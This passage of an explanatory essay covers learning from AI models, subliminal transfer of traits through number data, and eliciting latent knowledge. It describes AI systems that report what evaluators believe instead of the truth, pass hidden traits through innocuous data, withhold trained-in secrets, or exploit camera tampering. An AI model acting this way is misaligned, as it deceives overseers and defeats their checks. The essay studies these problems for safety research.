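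The grandmasters could explain individual moves. One described what a quiet queen move prevented and protected, and called the pawn advance it prepared "not natural". But the comments that Schut and colleagues quote don't state what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and the researchers say this isn't immediately clear to them either. Chick sexers also learned from corrected examples, but an outsider eventually found a one-sentence rule for their task. Nobody has yet found such rules for AlphaZero's concepts, and finding them may get harder as models improve. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in its deeper layers.

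### Giving a concept a new word

An idea that takes a set of puzzles to convey is awkward to discuss. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such ideas that both people and models can use. Researchers can add a new word to the model's embedding table, which stores the initial list of numbers for each token, and adjust only that word's numbers until it has the effect they want.

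In a small experiment, researchers created a word for what Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The answers gave some idea of what the word meant. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma's good answer was effusive, and its bad answer was a refusal to provide one.

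Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven habits, including flattery, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. They measured how far a word moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score).

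The words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and tested its answer by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. A stronger model compiled descriptions from Gemma's replies to twelve questions, and these closed 83% of the gap, so Gemma could often provide enough information for a usable description in plain English.

Some of Gemma's answers worked as instructions to models but made no sense to people. For the single-sentence word, it offered the synonym "lack". Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average to 15.8 sentences, 65% of the way to the training average. The same request reduced the median length of another model's answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, from 37 sentences to 4. People who read the synonym without running this test would probably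 dismiss it as a mistake.

The word for a habit of overusing "like" is the closest parallel to the cyclist. The word worked perfectly well, but Gemma's description of it closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even this came from the stronger model inferring the habit from how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, not from Gemma's account of the habit.

The researchers chose these seven habits and could already describe them. A harder test used answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones, a property that would be hard for anyone to explain to a writer. With a trained word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a trained word can convey to a model something that is hard to put into a sentence. But these experiments measured what models did, and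 a person who can use the word to get such answers may still be unable to recognise one.

A new word adds little when people can already describe the concept. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one new word to make a model give short answers and another to make it give answers suited to children. Ordinary instructions worked about as well as the first word and better than the second. When asked about the second word, the model sometimes produced made-up words such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were probably garbled versions of the new word, so a strange word from a model need not stand for a strange concept.

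### A love of cats, taught with numbers

A model that learns from another model's examples can pick up things nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no references to cats. The student may still answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

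Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. Their explanation is easiest to follow for a teacher that acquired its trait through a small change *δ* to its weights. This shifts the teacher's output on a number prompt by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student with the same starting weights has the same *J*. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights in proportion to *Jᵀ*(*Jδ*), and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

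*δ* · *JᵀJδ* = ‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever the trait has affected the numbers at all.

Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with the same two weights, *p* and *q*. Each model's number output is *p* + *q*, and its liking for cats is *p*. The teacher's trait raises its *p* by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. Training the student to match that output raises its *p* and *q* by ½ each, so its liking for cats rises by ½. In a model that started from different weights, the number output might depend on weights unrelated to cats. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a fuller version of this argument, which also relies on the teacher and student starting with identical matrices.

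A teacher that only has a prompt about cats can be treated similarly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises findings that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a vector pointing in a similar direction. Most of the effect comes from the few places where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, which is further evidence that the numbers contain no message about cats in any ordinary sense.

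The evidence is now mixed on whether traits can pass between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a liking for cats, dogs or tigers would pass between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models, in either direction. The students named the animal at most 1.3 percentage points more often than before training, and in four of the six cases they named it less often. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, even when they differed in starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Transfer sometimes worked better in one direction than the other. A shared starting point therefore seems helpful but not strictly necessary. Perhaps similar training can create similar links between traits and numbers.

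A person could read every number in the training data without finding anything about cats. Collins described human apprentices who pick up habits without either side noticing, but an observer could have seen those habits. Subliminal learning can still be detected with the right tools. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers the trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. The paper itself identifies traits from the changes in the student's weights. It also points out that a student that names cats may have acquired only the concept of cats, not the teacher's preference for them.

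### When every step is written down

Nothing in a computer-checked proof has to be learned from examples, because each line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a program checks every line. Readers don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), Michael Harris, who co-wrote an earlier declaration on AI by mathematicians, also describes expanding human understanding as the primary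 goal of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls what machines now produce the "residue" of mathematical work.

The objection makes sense if understanding includes knowing which step contains the main idea, why more obvious approaches fail and where else the method might work. A reader can verify a hundred thousand lines of proof without learning any of this, whereas the grandmasters may have gained a skill that nobody had put into words. But mathematicians can study a complete proof for as long as they like, and some will find the idea in it. A verified proof is already enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

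### Learning from a teacher that may be wrong

People who learn a skill from a model can better judge its work in that area, which is useful for safety, but they may also learn its mistakes. Schut and colleagues could safely use AlphaZero's moves as the answers because AlphaZero plays better than any person and the result of a game provides an independent check. Suppose doctors learned to read scans by studying a model's classifications, and the model had learned to associate one hospital's scanner with cancer. A doctor who picked up the same association would score higher on a test of agreement with the model, and only biopsies or later diagnoses would expose the error.

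Even someone who learns a sound skill from a model learns little about its other beliefs. A grandmaster who has learned from it when to give up the queen has no new evidence about whether its judgements on other subjects are correct, or whether it would report them honestly. Imitation is even less useful when the model's behaviour leaves out the fact in question. In Christiano's example of the tampered camera, someone who studied enough of the system's predictions might learn to forecast the camera's picture as well as the system does and still not know about the tampering.

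## What does this mean for getting a model to report what it knows?

People would have to get the system to report that someone has tampered with the camera in order to find out. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. They expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or clearly understand why the problem is hard. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still formalizing the problem and offered no solution.

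### A diamond, a camera and two ways to answer

In the original example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A neural network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show next, based on its footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and the system chooses actions whose videos they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the two videos look the same, people will rate them equally.

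More cameras would help for a while, but the system would then search for plans that get past those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there, since it must have taken the tampering into account to predict the picture correctly. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in words. Developers train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

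Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training if people judged every scene correctly. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If people judge all 1,000 training scenes correctly, both reporters give 1,000 correct answers. But in ten later scenes where a theft is hidden by tampering that nobody could spot, the direct translator reports all ten thefts and the human simulator reports none. If people had misjudged five of the training scenes, the direct translator would have matched only 995 of their answers, and training would have favoured the human simulator.

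Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the two with better training data. Someone could operate the vault while trying to fool other people, then label the scene according to what they did. If a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. These labels catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks all 100. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

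AI assistants could help people discover the physics, but this might cost far more than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues think a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily be much more expensive to train than a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the camera shows the same picture in both, a human simulator must give the same answers in both. But a reporter could also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond, and developers could not tell which answers were right.

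### When "diamond" is not one of the model's concepts

A direct translator is easy to imagine if the predictor has a concept much like the human concept of a diamond. If the predictor instead tracks what is at every position (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, the translator could search those positions for the diamond and check whether it lies inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor with messy categories that people would not recognise as concepts. Translating from those could require a very long and complicated procedure.

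A human simulator doesn't get more complicated in the same way, because it only has to model how a person thinks and read off the predicted video. If training tends to find simple solutions, it may produce a direct translator when the model thinks much as people do and a human simulator when it doesn't.

If the mismatch is large enough, the right answer may be unclear. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ask an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say no if someone poisoned the guests, but yes if they caught flu, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma.

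"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets most borderline cases aside and concentrates on "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. This restriction makes failures easier to recognise, but developers still have to translate the model's concepts into human ones, because a model may use very strange concepts to work out an ordinary fact.

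### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues use a model that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers can check its answers about these. Nobody has measured sunshine, so developers can't reward the model for correctly saying whether the sun shone, even if it could infer this from the other measurements.

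They define an honest answer as the model's best guess. If the model observes *o* and someone asks about *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible value *y*′,

where P stands for the model's own probabilities. A model that gives sunshine a probability of 60% and cloud 40% is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if the day was cloudy. A truthful answer is one that is actually correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. So will a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and ignores their accurate reports.

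Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the answer. This suggests a simple plan, which is to reward true answers wherever developers can recognise them. Their impossibility theorem shows why the plan comes with no guarantee. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Consider two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator believes.
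2. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The same answers then achieve both goals in every training situation.
3. A system that pursues agreement with the evaluator, and does so skilfully everywhere, therefore gets the highest possible reward throughout training.
4. If the training method has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.
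5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The system then gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own best guess is different.

Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be human. They also prove a stronger result, that if evaluators make mistakes in training and the system can predict them, every system that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. Suppose engineers who check code always miss one kind of bug. A model gets full marks only if it also calls code with that bug correct. Random mistakes do less damage, because a model can't score higher by trying to imitate them.

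The main theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that a dishonest system is possible, not that one is likely. Training methods favor some of the systems that fit the training data over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. It also cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Ordinary training might therefore produce an honest model, but developers could not confirm its honesty from its answers to questions they can check.

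Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the theorem does not cover cases where their concepts differ. It applies only to training that judges a model by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use internal states to choose between two equally successful models.

### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to change how a model generalises without looking inside it. Each training example comes with a description of the evaluator and its weaknesses. After training, developers describe an ideal evaluator and hope that the model answers accordingly. If a human simulator predicts what an evaluator who can't be fooled would say, it is in practice reporting what it believes to be true.

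In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt indicated it by describing the evaluator. When the prompt instead described an evaluator with *s* = 0, who gives no points for accepting wrong answers, the model was right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed, and those models still agreed with users too readily.

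This was an easy version of the problem, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward in training whenever *s* was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern that had been rewarded, whereas in the vault no training example rewards a report of tampering that people can't detect. In another experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on politically slanted texts labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels and 82% before any of this training, so the labels only reduced the damage done by the slanted texts.

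### Searching for truth inside the model

Christiano and colleagues thought developers would probably have to consider how a reporter computes its answers. For example, developers could penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's results. But if the predictor is enormous, looking up its conclusions may take more computation than simulating a person. Developers could also penalise reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation, since a reporter that simulates a person needs the predicted picture, which comes last. That fails if a thief tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether they are right.

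Other researchers looked for the truth in a model's activations. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method trains a probe on pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without being told which is correct. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts, training minimises

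loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]².

The first part of the loss is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part discourages the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also have a low loss. Suppose each question comes with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that scores the two possible answers 1 and 0 after "Banana", and 0 and 1 after "Shed", has a loss of zero, whatever the question. They tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. Many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word, and accuracy at telling positive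 reviews from negative ones fell to chance. When the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes detected Alice's opinion. This is the human simulator problem again, because a human judge's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had more success with labelled examples. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so 31 + 42 = 83 counts as true. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob, using the measure

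share recovered = (probe's score − untruthful score) / (truthful score − untruthful score).

The scores give the chance of ranking a true answer above a false one. The untruthful score averaged about 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap, for a score of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

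A model can therefore keep a readable version of the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the researchers had also trained these models to give Alice the right answers, and the questions used ordinary human concepts. A predictor that has never had to answer in human terms might not contain a readable version of the answer.

Later tests have shown that a probe can easily mislead. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes got almost every negated statement wrong, calling true ones false and false ones true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but tests that used only statements without "not" would have missed it.

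Newer methods also try to work without being given labels. One searches for a set of true and false labels that a model finds consistent and easy to predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this method on a deliberately impossible task, in which the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem did not involve the sun. An auditor's question could fail in the same way if it depends on a distinction the model does not make.

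Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on less convenient data. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth. When they mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, the methods' confidence was about as high on the value judgements, which had no correct answer, as on the mathematics. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger did better than expected at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. It ranked the safe command higher 87% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 67% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter version.

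No method was reliable across all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### Which remedy fits which reason?

ELK assumes that the model has a belief it could report. Friedl and colleagues build this into their framework by assuming that a system makes the best possible use of everything it knows, so any information it can use for one task is also available for others. Real models don't always work this way. Claude, for example, broke lines at the right width without having the count in a form it could report. A method that makes a model honest would not help with knowledge the model can't report.

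The table matches the four reasons why a question may fail to bring out something a model knows with four possible remedies.

| Reason | Better questions | Honesty training | Reading internal states | Learning from the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question was the wrong one | Usually enough | Little help | May suggest what to ask | Slow and unnecessary |
| The information does not reach the answer | Help if they make it reportable | Helps only if it also creates access | Can work if the information is in the activations | Can work for a skill that people can observe |
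| No human concept matches | Can narrow down the meaning | Little help, since an honest answer still uses the nearest word | Can supply partial descriptions and examples | Promising, given an independent check |
| The model withholds the answer | Sometimes get round it | The natural remedy, but without a guarantee | Can work without the model's cooperation | Fails if the behaviour hides the fact |

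Suppose a food company has a model that reads a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts what the protein does, including how it will perform in laboratory tests. The company tests for toxicity with a dye that colours dead cells. One promising enzyme kills cells but also breaks down the dye, so the test shows no toxicity. The model correctly predicts this result, but when the company asks whether the enzyme is safe, its output is that the enzyme is safe.

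The company should first find out whether the model has information that its answer about safety left out. Most enzymes pass the test, so the model may have predicted a pass without detecting anything unusual about this one. The company could ask it to predict the result with a dye that the enzyme can't break down. If it predicts dead cells, it has the missing information.

The model may have taken "safe" to mean "passes the safety test". If so, asking it instead whether living cells would survive contact with the enzyme could be enough to find out what it knows. But nobody would think to ask about the dye without already suspecting it. A tool that describes activations might help by mentioning the dye, just as descriptions mentioning Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. The company could then check the description by running the test again with another dye.

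**Information that doesn't reach the answer.** The model might use the enzyme's toxicity to predict test results but base its answers about safety on what people have written about similar enzymes. Training it to be honest would change nothing, because the process that writes its replies is already giving the best answer it can. A probe trained on known poisons and harmless proteins might find the information. Training the model on those same proteins could also teach it to use the information in its answers. ELK's reporter has an advantage here because it has access to the predictor's internal computations from the start. But once the information can reach the answer, the company faces the original ELK problem for every protein whose toxicity it can't check.

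**The model may have no matching concept.** It might group the enzyme with others that share some combination of shape and electric charge that no biologist has named, and predict a clean test for the whole group. It may then have no separate representation of dead cells, and it is doubtful whether it knows that the enzyme is toxic. Biologists would probably learn less from a tool that reads activations than from studying the proteins the model groups together and testing them with several dyes. If all of them killed cells, the model's category would have led the biologists to a discovery, but the evidence of toxicity would come from their experiments.

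**Withholding.** If the company has rewarded the model for approving products, it may have learned to leave out bad news that it could easily state. To imitate this situation, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue.

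The company could start the model's reply with "The main danger of this enzyme is". A model that knew of no danger might invent one, so the company would need to try the same opening on proteins it knows to be harmless. It could also use a probe, or the method in *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. Honesty training addresses the cause more directly, but success on proteins the company can check would not guarantee honesty about the rest. Imitating the model would backfire, because people who learned from its verdicts would learn to approve the enzyme.

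A human simulator would also answer that the enzyme is safe, because the company's scientists would believe so after seeing a clean test. The simulator may not have a hidden answer ready, because it may never use the information about toxicity when it writes its reply. In that case, starting the reply for it would probably produce only the dangers that the scientists would expect. The company could therefore mistake a failure of access for withholding, and spend its effort trying to get the model to reveal information that the process writing its answers doesn't use.

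### Honest and still wrong about itself

Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest model can say false things about itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, that may have been its best guess about its own method. If so, it was honest but mistaken. A model's computation can be latent to the model itself, meaning that the process writing the answer has no access to the steps. Making the model more honest would not correct its explanation, though a model with a better sense of its limits might say that it doesn't know how it got the answer.

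One could object that Claude had no belief about its method and simply wrote what such explanations usually contain. In that case, the definition of honesty would not apply. Either way, a false explanation of this kind is not evidence that the model lies about other things.

A model that reported reliably on the world would still be very useful even if its account of its own reasoning were wrong. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the guards of the vault need to know whether the diamond is there, not how the thief tampered with the camera or how the predictor worked it out. They can reject a plan as soon as they learn from the reporter that the video is misleading. Likewise, the food company can reject the enzyme once it learns that cells would die, even if the model's account of how it reached that conclusion is made up.

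The reply works best when people can check the answer, as the company can by changing the dye. When they can't, they may need to know how the model reached its answer to judge how far to trust it. The model could be right about most proteins for a bad reason, like the imagined model that associated one hospital's scanner with cancer.

Some important questions are also about the model itself, such as whether it would behave differently if nobody were watching. The most basic is whether the reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. The company can't find out by asking, since a human simulator would give whatever answer the company was inclined to believe.
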